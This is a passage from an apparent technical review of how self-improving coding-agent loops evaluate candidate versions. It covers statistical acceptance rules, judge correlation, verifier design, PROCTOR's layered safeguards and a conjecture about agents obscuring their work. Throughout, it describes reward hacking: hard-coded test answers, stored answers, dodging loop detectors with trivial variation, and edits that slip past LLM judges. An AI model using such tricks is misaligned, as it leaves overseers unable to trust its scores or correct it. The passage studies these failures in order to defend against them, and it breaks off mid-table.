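In a self-improvement loop, a sudden fall in cost is more useful as a reason to inspect a version than as part of its score. The fall may come from a real improvement. The DGM's agents, for example, learned to replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file, which should save tokens. But the fall may also be noise, since the cost of identical runs varies. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) therefore ran each of eight baseline settings three times to measure the normal variation before judging any change.

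If the fall is larger than normal variation, a reviewer can read the logs of the tasks where it was largest. A stronger test is to change the task so that the old answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues did this by giving their models a false hint, which the hacking models copied. An agent with a better method should solve the changed task and still use few resources.

### Rerunning tasks and trying new ones

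An agent's score changes between identical runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses and at two temperature settings, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For a given setup, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose its most likely next token, did not remove the variation. Small numerical differences in the software that runs the model can change one token, and the runs then diverge, often within the first few percent of their text. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists further causes, including ambiguous tasks, tool errors and delays in the environment.

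Repeated runs also show how reliable an agent is. The model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. A single success rate does not show this difference, which matters to a user who will run the agent once.

According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. A standard formula gives the same numbers. If the score has a standard deviation of s between runs and the true gain is d, each version needs about

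n = 2 × (2.8s / d)²

runs for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level. With s = 1.5 points, n is 9 for a gain of 2 points and 36 for a gain of 1.

Rerunning the same tasks removes luck in the run, but not luck in the choice of tasks. Suppose an agent attempts N randomly chosen tasks k times each. The variance of its score is

(B + W/k) / N,

where B is the variance in difficulty between tasks and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. For an agent that solves 40% of tasks overall, B + W is 0.24. A standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs on 500 tasks implies that W is about 0.11, which leaves 0.13 for B.

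| Test | Attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, once each | 50 | 6.9 points |
| 50 tasks, ten times each | 500 | 5.3 points |
| 500 tasks, once each | 500 | 2.2 points |

For the same number of attempts, new tasks reduce the error much more than reruns do. Reruns are more useful for comparing two versions on the same tasks, because differences in task difficulty largely cancel. But the result applies only to those tasks, and a version tuned to them can score higher in every rerun.

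Rerunning a task does not reveal a hack that works every time, and the hack may even look better than honest work. An agent that honestly solves a task 80% of the time has a 33% chance of passing it five times in a row, while one with a stored answer always passes. Testing on new tasks reveals a stored answer, but not a hack that exploits a flaw in the scorer.

### How much evidence a change should need

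Many loops keep a candidate whenever it scores higher than the current version. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule in loops that edited the prompts of small Qwen models and scored them on the same 40 problems every round. On mathematics problems, the loops accepted 13 to 21 changes per run even when no large improvement was available. On 120 separate problems, 72% to 100% of the accepted changes brought no gain.

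PACE replaces the rule with a kind of bet. It gives the candidate and the incumbent the same problems and ignores those that both solve or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the candidate solves a problem, and by 0.5 whenever only the incumbent does. PACE accepts the candidate once the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins without a loss or ten wins with one loss. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the stake does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

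In the same loops, PACE accepted fewer than one change per run on average. ZayxShawn then planted a harmful instruction in the prompt so that removing it would bring a large gain, and PACE accepted only that removal. Removing a milder instruction would have gained about 18 points, but PACE gained 14, because stricter acceptance also misses some real improvements.

The 1-in-20 limit applies to each candidate separately. A run with 80 worthless candidates could still accept up to four of them on average. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, instead set one error limit δ for the whole run and divide it among the tests. One of their schedules gives test number k an allowance of

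δ / (k(k + 1)).

If δ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5% and the tenth gets 0.045%. Under PACE's betting rule, a candidate would need 10 straight wins in the first test and 19 in the tenth.

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of a program that adjusts a numerical calculation. With a quick screen on eight tasks, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. With their method, no run did, but it needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations as the quick screen. An ordinary 5% test for each candidate also made no false acceptances and used slightly fewer evaluations than their method, so this experiment does not show that the method's shared limit was necessary.

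The method was also tried on an image classifier. The system accepted the first candidate, which gained 11.7 points on the development images and 11.9 on separate confirmation images. It rejected the second, which gained 0.4 points on the development images but lost 0.02 in the confirmation test. Each confirmation compared the candidate with the current version on 25,000 draws from the confirmation images and took about half a minute. At the DGM's cost of about $6 per task, 25,000 agent runs would cost nearly $150,000.

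An overall gain can also hide losses on tasks that the incumbent already solved. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, propose an acceptance rule that measures the two separately. Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate. Let L be the candidate's average improvement on the tasks that the incumbent fails, multiplied by Z, and let D be the average size of the change on the tasks it solves. The overall gain is then at least

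L − (1 − Z)D.

The rule accepts a candidate if the estimate of L is at least τ, the estimate of D is at most δ, and the guaranteed gain stays positive after an allowance for measurement error:

τ − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0.

Here δ is the largest change the designers allow on solved tasks, Z is the estimated failure rate, and each ε is the possible error in one estimate. Suppose the incumbent fails 40% of tasks, τ is 0.10 and δ is 0.05. With errors of 0.03 for L and D and 0.02 for Z, the left side is about 0.02, so a candidate can pass. If all the errors double, the left side falls to about −0.03, and the rule rejects every candidate until there is more data.

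The rule is cautious because it treats every change on the solved tasks, even an improvement, as a possible loss. An alternative rule subtracts only measured losses and can accept some candidates that the first rejects. But any reliable rule needs more runs as the agent approaches a perfect score, because the remaining gains get smaller. Cai and colleagues prove that, at a fixed failure rate, the worst-case number of runs grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining gap, so halving the gap can double the number of runs.

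One experiment tested how often a strict rule accepts changes on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems. A model proposed harness changes under three conditions: without feedback, after seeing its own solutions, and after seeing both its solutions and which of them had passed. Each condition produced 96 outputs in 24 pools of four. To qualify, a change had to add at least 5 points to overall success by solving tasks that the incumbent failed. Success on the tasks that the incumbent solved could fall by no more than 50 points. The system had to establish both with statistical confidence on 48 tasks.

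Of the 288 outputs, only two qualified, both from the method without feedback. Cai and colleagues then ran the incumbents and all valid candidates three more times on each of 56 other tasks. Judged by their averages in these runs, 95 outputs met the target, including the two that had qualified. Many of the other 93 may have met it by luck, because this count did not allow for error. But at least one rejected change was a real improvement. It succeeded in 89 of the 168 new runs, while the incumbent succeeded in 56. Its estimated contribution in the first test was 14.6 points, but the lower confidence bound was 3.8, below the required 5.

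The target was also looser than the theory requires to guarantee a gain. In the setting of that rejected change, the incumbent had solved 17 of the 56 tasks. A loss of 50 points on those 17 tasks would lower overall success by about 15 points, three times the required gain. A target strict enough to guarantee a gain would have been even harder to meet with 48 tasks.

### Repeated actions without progress

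A loop can also run for weeks without improving anything. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* describes an agent that ran a consumer website for about six weeks. The loop judged its own cycles and accepted any that produced a new way of analysing the problem. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups, payments and search listings stayed flat or at zero. The agent noticed the stagnation, but its analysis of it could also count as progress.

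The researchers then added a rule that counts how many days the real metrics have been flat. Once the count passes a threshold, the loop can accept a cycle in only three ways:

- The agent puts a real mechanism for attracting users into operation.
- It improves the product in a way that an external check with simulated users confirms.
- It escalates a yes-or-no decision.

The researchers began judging the agent by real outcomes, so more analysis or rewording of its policies no longer counted. The agent then switched from analysis to releasing changes. This was one deployment without a control group, so the switch may have had other causes.

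A controlled pilot in the same study tested the source of the judgement, but not the day counter. An agent edited a signup website for simulated users over six cycles, with three runs of each arrangement. The average number of signups started at 33.3. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but signups did not rise in 56% of them.

| What decided whether to keep a change | Highest signups | Final signups |
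|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and changes | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The measured number of signups | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Signups could not fall under the third arrangement, because it accepted only changes that raised them. The stronger model accepted 40% of the changes that failed to raise signups and rejected 37.5% of those that did. On a second task, where the files showed whether the agent had met the requirements, the model made no such errors. But the signup count was also a proxy. It rewarded the agent for removing email verification, which could let in fake accounts on a real website.

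A day counter can miss stagnation or signal it falsely. If a website gets one chance signup every ten days on average, it has only a 25% chance of going 14 days without one, so a counter that resets at every signup would often miss two weeks of stagnation. A useful change may also take weeks to affect payments, and a strict rule could block the analysis or maintenance needed for the next improvement.

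Designers can also look for stagnation within a single task and stop an agent that repeats the same action. An agent can evade a simple detector, such as one that stops it after five identical commands, by adding a different comment to each command, renaming a temporary file or alternating between two searches that return the same results. Selection could favour such superficial variation, because versions that the detector stops less often have more chances to score. The website agent did something similar when it produced a new analysis in every cycle while nothing else changed.

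A detector that compares the results of actions, such as the files changed or the errors returned, is harder to evade, though an agent can also make trivial changes to files. Counting the steps since the agent last passed a new hidden test leaves less room for evasion. But a limit on that count will also stop an honest agent that is rebuilding a large program and can't pass any new tests until it has nearly finished.

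## Combining the signals into one decision

Tests, hidden outcomes, cost and repetition can give conflicting results for the same candidate, but the loop still has to keep it or discard it. Designers therefore need a rule for combining these signals into one decision, and some rules are much easier to hack than others.

Suppose the incumbent has a hidden outcome of 0.50 and the loop proposes two candidates, an honest one and one that has hard-coded the answers to the visible tests. Each signal runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

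| Signal | Honest candidate | Hacked candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tests | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Hidden outcome | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Cheapness | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Absence of loops | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.80 |

### Sums, gates, fronts and alarms

A weighted sum multiplies each signal s_i by a weight w_i and adds the results:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄.

The loop keeps the candidate with the highest S. With equal weights, this is the hacked candidate. Its hidden outcome is 0.24 lower than the honest candidate's, but its other three signals are 0.91 higher in total, which outweighs the loss in the sum. Looking up an answer is quick and takes few steps, so the hack improves the cost and the absence of loops as well as the test score. The honest candidate gets the higher S only if the hidden outcome has more than about 56% of the weight and the other signals share the rest equally.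 Designers could not know this threshold in advance, because it depends on how much the hack improves the other signals.

Sequential acceptance gates set a minimum g_i for each signal s_i, and the loop keeps a candidate only if s_i ≥ g_i for every signal. A gate that requires a hidden outcome of at least 0.50, the incumbent's level, rejects the hacked candidate and passes the honest one, regardless of any saving in cost. The order of the gates doesn't affect which candidates pass, so it makes sense to run the ones that use the fewest resources first. But false rejections add up. Three gates that each wrongly reject 10% of honest candidates together reject 27% of them if their errors are independent. If several candidates pass, the loop also needs a way to choose among them.

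Another option is to keep every version that no other version beats. One version beats another if it is at least as good on every signal and better on at least one. The unbeaten versions form a Pareto front. In the example, this rule keeps the honest candidate but doesn't remove the hacked one, because the hacked one is better on three signals and the honest one is better on the fourth.

A Pareto front also becomes less selective as designers add signals. If the signals are unrelated, about 5 of 80 candidates remain on the front with two signals and about 25 with four. The front is therefore better for keeping an archive of possible parents than for choosing a version to release. Designers can narrow it by adding minimum requirements. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) combines a front for cost and accuracy with a minimum accuracy and a maximum cost. In the example, requiring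 a hidden outcome of at least 0.50 would leave only the honest candidate.

An alarm on disagreement compares signals that ought to move together. For example, it might flag any candidate whose visible score exceeds its hidden outcome by more than 0.25. The gap is 0.09 for the honest candidate and 0.69 for the hacked one, so only the hacked one sets off the alarm. A person or a more resource-intensive check then has to find out why the signals disagree. The alarm misses any hack that raises both signals.

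### What independent checks are worth

Combining checks helps most when they miss different hacks. Suppose three checks each miss 20% of hacks, and a candidate has to pass all three. If their errors are independent, a hack has a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of getting through. If all three miss the same hacks, the chance is 20%, the same as with one check.

Even 0.8% is a high rate for a long search. If a loop proposes 80 hacked candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.992⁸⁰, or about 47%. To bring that chance below 5%, the designers would need five independent checks of the same quality.

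Real checks usually lie between the two extremes, and a small shared weakness can undo most of the benefit. Suppose each of three checks misses 20% of hacks, including 5% that fool all three for the same reason, and the checks err independently on the other 95%. Then 5.4% of hacks pass all three, nearly seven times the rate for independent checks, and among 80 hacked candidates at least one is almost certain to pass. Adding more checks with the same weakness cannot bring the rate below 5%.

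Panels of LLM judges have this problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine models made the same mistakes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, 51 in total, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of J judges into an effective number of independent judges:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

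With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Under this formula, adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Repeating a check helps only against random errors. Lu (2026) proves in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* that a majority vote over independent runs of a randomised verifier makes it more reliable without changing which solutions it accepts. If a judge recognises a certain hack 80% of the time, the majority of three independent runs recognises it about 90% of the time. But if the judge usually approves the hack, adding runs makes the majority even more likely to approve it.

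### Ensembles and composite rewards

Researchers studied combined evaluators in language model training before using them in harness loops. A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its scores then guide further training. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) reports that ensembles of reward models reduced hacking compared with a single one. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Even the more diverse ensembles did not eliminate hacking, because their members shared some error patterns.

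Later theory supports both findings. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a guarantee for ensembles of unbiased reward models, whose independent errors average out. It also notes that ensemble members often come from the same base model, and that averaging cannot remove the mistakes they share.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement between judges is a poor measure of this danger. In the simplest version of their model, each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all the judges share and a part u of its own. For J judges,

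variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Disagreement here means the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean, so an error that all the judges share does not affect it. As a result, a panel that agrees more can be much less accurate. For example, if four judges have a shared error variance of 0.9 and an individual error variance of 0.1, their average error has a variance of 0.93 and their disagreement is 0.08. If the two variances are swapped, the error variance falls to 0.33 while the disagreement rises to 0.68.

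Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates polished answers by one point, the scores are the same as if those answers were one point better. Distinguishing the two cases requires an outside measure of quality, but noise in that measure looks like a shared error of the judges. Afrin and Shihab therefore propose two outside measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact verifier and a judge not on the panel.

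Their model also bounds how much a search can exploit the remaining error. If the average error behaves roughly like a normal variable with variance v, the winner among K candidates has a score that overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant bias. This bound is only 1.7 times as large for 1,000 candidates as for 10. It does not cover errors as large as the one caused by the rare scorer bug described earlier.

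Alarms that rely on judges need careful design for the same reason. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Qualixar OS*, presents a system for running teams of agents that watches for four signs of gaming:

- The judges' scores diverge.
- Stated confidence differs from observed accuracy by more than 0.15.
- Scores rise more than 1.5 times as fast as predicted.
- New designs become less varied.

At medium risk the system changes the judge model, and at high risk it discards the round and uses a new panel. Some of the thresholds look wrong. For example, the first alarm fires when the entropy of the judges' verdicts falls below 0.3, but entropy is low when judges agree, so consensus would trigger the alarm.

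Another alarm measures how far a judge's scores have drifted from its earlier ones, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence with a threshold of 0.877. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is at most 1, and 87% of a judge's ratings could be values it had never given before without triggering the alarm. With natural logarithms, the maximum is about 0.69, so the alarm could never fire. Bhardwaj reports no test of whether the alarms catch hacks. In a small simulation of the improvement loop, the average score fell from 0.564 to 0.519 over three rounds, a change that was not statistically significant.

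Composite rewards combine different kinds of signal instead of several judgments of the same kind. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) trained models on medical questions and added penalties for revealing the answer before the reasoning and for breaking the required format. Such penalties can block tricks the designers already know about.

*RLVP* (2026) penalises specific harmful actions that a program can detect, while the reward for the final outcome still drives the training. Compared with training on the outcome alone, the penalty reduced destructive actions by a factor of six. The agent also issued more productive commands, so it had not simply learned to do less. The paper sets four conditions for a useful penalty:

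- It applies to a concrete action that a program can verify.
- The outcome reward remains the main incentive to complete the task.
- The agent earns credit for the permitted alternative.
- The agent can find this alternative early in training, and it is hard to game.

The first condition excludes penalties for a lack of progress, because a lack of progress is not an action. A loop could penalise an agent for running the same command ten times, but an alarm or a limit handles general stagnation better.

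It matters whether a verifier wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects, as well as how often it errs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained small models against seven flawed verifiers, each with a fault in a different stage of the reward calculation, and compared the results with an exact reward. One verifier that accepted too much lowered the true reward in every replication, and another lenient one led to even worse hacking. The experiments covered only one kind of task and one training method, but the result plausibly applies to harness loops too, because a wrong acceptance gives the search something to exploit, while a wrong rejection mainly wastes a candidate.

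### Signals that make different mistakes

Two signals with the same accuracy can be worth combining if they fail on different cases. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) tested this on agents that call software tools. A small open model read each proposed call and produced several signals. One, the verdict, was the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the call was correct. Another was the likelihood it assigned to the values in the call, such as a date or an account number.

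The table shows how well each signal ranked correct calls above wrong ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Set of tool calls | Verdict | Likelihood of values | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required value is missing | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.697 |
| Parallel calls | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.695 |
| Nested calls | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.655 |
| General calls, basic set | 0.733 | 0.633 | 0.720 |
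| General calls, long set | 0.719 | 0.640 | 0.700 |

The combination beat both signals on the first three sets and scored slightly below the verdict on the last two. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gains to the verdict detecting calls that are wrong as a whole, while the likelihood is better at finding one wrong value. Part of the gain in the first row comes from using a trained combination, measured on a subset of the calls, whereas a plain average reached about 0.62. On nested calls, adding another likelihood-based signal lowered the score from 0.655 to 0.625.

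Combining the signals mainly protected against choosing the wrong one. Across the sets, the combination was never more than 0.019 below the best available signal, while always using the verdict or the likelihood alone could fall about 0.17 to 0.18 below it.

These results depend on knowing whether a high or low value of each signal is good. On some sets, a high likelihood indicated a wrong call, because a common default value scored as more likely than the unusual value the user wanted. Averaging such a signal without reversing it can push the result below chance, so Zhao and colleagues set the direction using separate labelled cases. Low cost can also be either a good or a bad sign in a self-improvement loop. The study used agents that were not optimising for the combined score, so the benefit might shrink once a loop selects for that score.

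Tests written by people and tests written by models also seem to make different mistakes. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a harness that writes a verifier for an agent's task without seeing a solution. They checked the official verifiers, removed the errors they found, and then compared the verdicts of the official and generated verifiers. The generated verifiers mostly erred by rejecting correct work, while the official ones more often erred by accepting wrong work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the generated verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

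Whether to combine the two depends on which error is more costly. Suppose an official verifier accepts 20% of bad work and 95% of good work, while a generated one accepts 5% of bad work and 45% of good work. If their errors are independent, the possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Bad work accepted | Good work accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Official verifier alone | 20% | 95% |
| Both must accept | 1% | 43% |
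| Either may accept | 24% | 97% |

Requiring both removes most of the bad work but also more than half of the good. This might be acceptable in a loop that proposes candidates with little effort, although the loop would also lose the rare large improvements it needs most. Designers could instead send disagreements to human review, but in this example reviewers would also have to check 54.5% of the good work.

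Adding checks can make a verifier worse. On customer-service tasks, removing the rules on what Veritas should check and how strictly lowered its agreement with the official verdicts from 0.79 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance. Without these rules, Veritas wrote more checks and rejected more correct work. The same coding agent scored higher, at 0.56, with none of the added guidance.

Veritas also ranks its evidence by how easily an agent can fake it. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so, but the database shows whether the booking still exists. When the conversation and the database conflict, Veritas relies on the database. In one case, a verifier from a plain coding agent accepted a run because the conversation mentioned a date of birth, but Veritas's verifier rejected it because the database had no record of an identity check.

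The researchers improved Veritas itself with a loop that put each edit through two checks. A mechanical check first rejected edits that could fit individual tasks, such as those that named a task or a benchmark. The remaining edits had to improve Veritas's agreement with the official verdicts on separate validation tasks. Only four of 32 rounds produced an accepted edit. Zhang and colleagues have not yet used the generated verifiers to select versions in a self-improvement loop, so it is unclear how reliable they would be in that role.

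### Which check has the last word

Wahi drew a similar lesson about authority from eleven kinds of evaluation failure in the team's prompt-rewriting loops. In the resulting system, PROCTOR, a mechanical rejection can override a judge's approval, but never the reverse. The Critic diagnoses failures, the Optimizer drafts an edit to the prompt, and the Teacher grades the draft. All three are language models without tools. Only a fourth component, the Orchestrator, can apply an edit or run the tests, so no component can both propose and apply a change.

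PROCTOR applies an edit only if it passes every mechanical check and the Teacher approves it. It then keeps the edit only if the share of training cases that the agent passes does not fall. Because an edit must meet all of these conditions, the Teacher's approval cannot make up for a failed check.

Five layers protect the process:

- **Sealed workspaces.** The agent under test has no access to earlier results or stored answers.
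- **Restricted models.** The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher start each round with no memory and see only what the Orchestrator sends them.
- **Mechanical checks.** An edit can normally add one example and change two instructions. It must not tell the agent to read files or run commands, and the prompt must still produce the agreed output format.
- **Frozen hidden cases.** The Orchestrator splits the cases once and reads only the overall pass rate on the hidden ones.
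- **Canary cases.** Each set includes a case that no honest agent can pass.

The idea for canary cases came from the faulty reference answer that treated a full stop as a fatal violation. A perfect score now triggers an audit, because an agent cannot earn one honestly. If a set of 47 cases has one canary, the highest honest score is 46 out of 47, or 98%. A canary can expose copied answers even if nobody knows how the agent obtained them. It fails if the agent copies only some answers, or recognises the canary and deliberately avoids matching its reference answer.

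Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the scoring guide | 1 |
| The agent passed a canary case | 1 |

The six edits that lowered the pass rate had already passed the mechanical checks, and the Teacher had approved them. One cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The two edits with too many examples came from a design mistake, because the instructions to the models allowed three new examples but the mechanical check allowed only one. The placeholder is a doubtful success because, by Wahi's account, an early prototype accepted it and a person caught the problem later. Only a few of the 13 events are therefore clear evidence that the added layers stopped a hack.

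PROCTOR's final gate also has a gap. R covers the training cases, which the Critic can see. The hidden cases only trigger a warning, when the training pass rate rises and the hidden pass rate does not. If the hacked candidate in the example got past the mechanical checks and the Teacher, PROCTOR would warn about it but keep it. But most of Wahi's hidden sets are too small to support a firm rejection.

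Wahi admits several other weaknesses. The Teacher is itself an LLM judge, and it reads edits written to persuade it. After a rejection the Optimizer can try up to three times in the same conversation, so it may learn what this Teacher accepts instead of writing a better edit. The mechanical scan for forbidden instructions only matches known phrases, so it misses new wording. Wahi also leaves to a separate paper PROCTOR's effect on the agents' performance and its comparison with another optimiser.

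Checking an edit's text takes far fewer tokens than testing the agent. In one run on 100 cases, the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000 tokens, while testing the agent used about 45 million. Running the mechanical checks and the Teacher first therefore saves money whenever they reject an edit.

*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sequence but gives past performance and hidden cases more influence. It edits an agent's prompts, tools and code in batches of 40 training tasks. A quality gate first checks each edit for shortcuts. An LLM judge scores how directly the edit copies failed questions and their answers into the harness, and the gate rejects any edit that scores above 0.8. The gate also rejects any edit that adds more than five examples to a file.

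A performance gate then compares the candidate with the current agent on the present batch and the two before it. If A(x, B) is the accuracy of version x on batch B, the gate accepts the candidate when

A(candidate, current batch) − A(current agent, current batch) ≥ δ,

and its accuracy falls by no more than ε on either earlier batch. Jiang and colleagues set δ to 0 and ε to 0.025. One task in a batch of 40 is worth 0.025, so a candidate can lose one task on each earlier batch. It does not have to gain any on the present one, although the paper describes improvement as a requirement. The gate can therefore accept a small overall loss, and several such losses could follow one another.

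The system limits this damage by testing all the accepted versions on a separate validation set after each pass through the training tasks, then continuing from the best. Unlike in PROCTOR, results on these hidden cases determine which version survives. This protection may weaken over time because the loop can reuse the same validation set up to 20 times.

On questions about telecom networks, the complete system raised accuracy from 43.4% to 86.9%. Without the quality gate it reached 80.1%, which suggests that blocking copied answers and excess examples helped on new questions. Accuracy fell further, to 57.8%, when the system no longer diagnosed failed attempts by comparing them with successful ones, which it had produced by giving the agent the right answers. Jiang and colleagues did not test the system without its performance gate, so the experiment does not measure the combined effect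 of the two gates.

The quality gate is also easier to get past than PROCTOR's mechanical checks, because a language model decides whether an edit leaks answers, and after a rejection the optimiser receives the reason and can revise the edit up to three times. A simple text comparison could check for copied questions before the language model reviews the edit, and it would take very little compute.

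### When the combination becomes the target

Jarmak objects that averaging test results, style checks and a judge's score only gives the agent another single number to optimise. The weights determine in advance which failures an agent can offset with gains elsewhere, as the hacked candidate did with its low cost. Jarmak supports this with a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues on when a proxy is hackable. If an agent could adopt any possible behaviour and two measures rank some behaviours differently, raising one measure may lower the other. The theorem does not predict how much searching it takes to find such a case.

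Jarmak proposes separating the signals by control point, owner and time. A gate can read its rules from the accepted version of the code, so that a candidate's edit cannot change the rules used to evaluate it. If the rules are missing, the gate fails the candidate. A group other than the one that releases the agent can set the thresholds. Some outcomes can be measured later, such as whether a code change is still in use after 30 days.

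Failing a fixed requirement can rule out a candidate. Outcome measures estimate whether accepted changes helped, and diagnostic scores help explain a result but don't decide it. People decide when a warning justifies rejection. In the example, a bad hidden outcome would be enough to reject the hacked candidate, while cost and loops would help a reviewer understand how it passed its tests at such a low cost.

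A failed check also needs a different response from a check that did not run. Jarmak recommends recording a result as indeterminate if, for example, the test machine ran out of time. The system can then repeat the check on the same candidate and record every attempt. Unrecorded retries would weaken the gate. If a faulty candidate has a 5% chance of passing by accident, five attempts raise that chance to 23%.

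Separate gates only partly answer the objection. A sequence of gates still produces a single decision to accept or reject, and a loop will keep any hack that passes. The limits proved by Moser and colleagues also apply, because a combination of automatic gates is itself an automatic gate. Separation only prevents a candidate from making up for a serious failure with small gains elsewhere and from rewriting the rule used to judge it.

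There is little direct evidence for Jarmak's proposal. Its main published support is a 2022 study of software testing, in which a search guided by two different measures found failures that searches guided by only one of them missed. The study did not involve coding agents. Jarmak's own check on whether changes survive for 30 days has never run on live data.

No published study appears to have tested verification, cost, repetition and outcome signals together in one self-improvement loop. AIDE² comes close, with a private grade, averaged runs and a fixed budget, but it uses cost only as a limit. SEAL bases its final decision on a hidden outcome. SEA-Eval measures success and token use together but does not select versions. Cai and colleagues combine hidden tasks with repeated runs.

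Cost is one likely reason for the gap. To measure what each signal adds, researchers would have to run the same loop in five configurations, one with all four signals and four with a different signal removed in turn. Running each configuration three times would cost about $330,000 at the DGM's price of about $22,000 per run.

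## Keeping the evaluation ahead of an improving agent

Checks that work on the current agent may fail on a later version. That version may solve every test, so scores no longer separate the candidates, or it may produce work the evaluator cannot follow.

### When the work becomes harder to assess

Wang and Huang proved that an agent neglects whatever a finite evaluation leaves out. They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will make its work harder to assess. In what they call the Goodhart regime, the agent shifts effort toward the qualities that earn a reward but does not weaken the evaluation. In the Campbell regime, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, the agent also spends effort on weakening the evaluation, through the work it produces and without changing the evaluator's code.

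Suppose a reviewer has time to read 500 lines of code carefully. An early agent submits changes of 300 lines, while a later one takes on harder jobs that need 2,000 lines, so the reviewer checks only a quarter of each change. Wang and Huang assume a passive loss of this kind, in which the evaluation never covers more as the agent becomes more capable. The conjecture adds a strategic loss, in which the later agent could do a job in 500 lines but writes 2,000 so that the reviewer misses more.

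In the model, an agent with capability B uses m of it to obscure its work and has B − m left for the work itself. Obscuring reduces the evaluation's coverage from K₀ to K₀ − h(m), where h describes how well the obscuring succeeds. Wang and Huang conjecture that the agent obscures nothing below some capability threshold B* and starts obscuring above it. A weak agent gains more from doing the work, but the returns on extra work diminish, so a strong enough agent gains more from obscuring it. Just above the threshold, a more capable agent could produce worse results for its designers, which Wang and Huang call a "capability trap".

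Nobody has proved this conjecture. The argument for a threshold depends on how the benefit of obscuring grows with capability, and Wang and Huang have not shown that it grows steadily. In their main model, an agent that reduces coverage loses reward, because a quality earns more reward when the evaluation measures it. The conjecture therefore needs an extra payoff from gaming, which they assume but do not derive. Even the passive loss is uncertain, since a more capable agent may write clearer code.

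The evidence is mixed. One checker missed far more of a stronger model's wrong answers than a weak model's, which fits the passive loss. On *SpecBench*, however, stronger models tended to have smaller gaps between visible and hidden results. Neither finding concerns deliberate obscuring.

To test directly whether an evaluator misses more faults as agents improve, researchers could keep the evaluator fixed, plant the same faults in the work of increasingly capable agents, and measure how many the evaluator finds. To test whether an agent strategically makes its work harder to evaluate, they could give it the same task with and without an evaluator. If its work became longer and more convoluted only when an evaluator scored it, and was no better, that would be evidence that it does.

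### Four verifiers for coding agents

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward function stays effective as a coding agent improves, so the verifier has to improve too. The paper describes the quality of a signal by three properties:

- Scalability is whether training can get enough of the signal at a reasonable cost.
- Faithfulness is how much of the user's intent the signal reflects.
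- Robustness is whether it stays faithful on unusual inputs and under optimisation.

An evaluation signal should be fast, faithful to what the user wants, and robust to exploitation, but most signals have only two of these properties. Tests are fast and fairly robust but cover little of what the user wants. LLM judges are fast and cover more, but a strong model can exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust but too slow. The team tried four kinds of verifier in experiments that trained a model's weights rather than editing a harness.

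The verifier for bug fixing was a set of tests. A language model first removed tasks whose instructions were unclear or whose tests checked something else. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

The team then added a monitor that read the commands, network requests and edits in each run. Training penalised runs that matched a list of known shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix. Periodically, another model inspected recent runs and added new shortcuts to the list. The table shows averages over three benchmarks.

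| Training | Passed with a flagged shortcut | Passed without one | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 28.6% | 40.2% | 68.8% |
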